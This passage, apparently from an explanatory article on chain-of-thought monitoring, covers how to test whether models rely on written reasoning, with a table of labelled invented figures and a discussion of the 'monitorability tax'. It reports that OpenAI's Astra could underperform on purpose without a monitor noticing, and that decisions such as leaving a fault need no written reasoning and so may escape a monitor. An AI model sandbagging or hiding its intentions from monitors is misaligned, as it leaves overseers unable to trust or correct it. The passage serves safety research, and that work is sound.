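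| Swaps (invented figures) | Older model, answer only | Older model, with reasoning | Newer model, answer only | Newer model, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 20 | 23% | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| 80 | 20% | 92% | 24% | 98% |

With 20 swaps, the older model has to write out its working. The newer model does nearly as well without written reasoning as with it, so if the designer keeps using 20 swaps, a correct answer is no longer evidence that the model used what it wrote. The designer would not notice this from the scores with reasoning, because they barely change.

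A third version of the test would have the model write irrelevant text before answering. Extra text can help by giving a model more computation, as it may have done for the maze models trained on swapped traces. If irrelevant text helps as much as reasoning, the model needs only the extra computation that writing provides.

The problems should be new, so that the model can't recall the answers. Some must also be too hard for the model to solve without written reasoning. Astra did so well on the longest problems in the existing benchmark that the researchers could only roughly estimate its limit, and they say reliable measurements will need longer tasks. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off, which makes the test harder for outsiders to run.

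The test also assumes that the model is trying. A model that deliberately failed without its written reasoning would appear to depend on it. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose, when instructed to, without a monitor noticing. A high score without written reasoning shows that the model can do the task without it, but a low score is weaker evidence that the model needs it.

When a model no longer needs written reasoning to solve a task, the designer can make the task longer, but mostly only in training and testing. A company can't make a customer's refund request harder so that its agent has to reason in writing, but it could use a less capable model. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can often match a larger one reasoning briefly, and is easier to monitor. They call the extra computation and any small loss of ability a *monitorability tax*.

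The designer also has to consider how much writing the unintended route needs. Repairing a large program may take pages of reasoning, while deciding to leave one fault in it may take none, so a model can rely heavily on its chain of thought without ever writing down that decision. OpenAI's tests of Astra show the difference. When the model had to solve a secret mathematics problem alongside its main task, a monitor that could read everything and was looking for irrelevant mathematics always caught it. But OpenAI thinks it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly trying to underperform.
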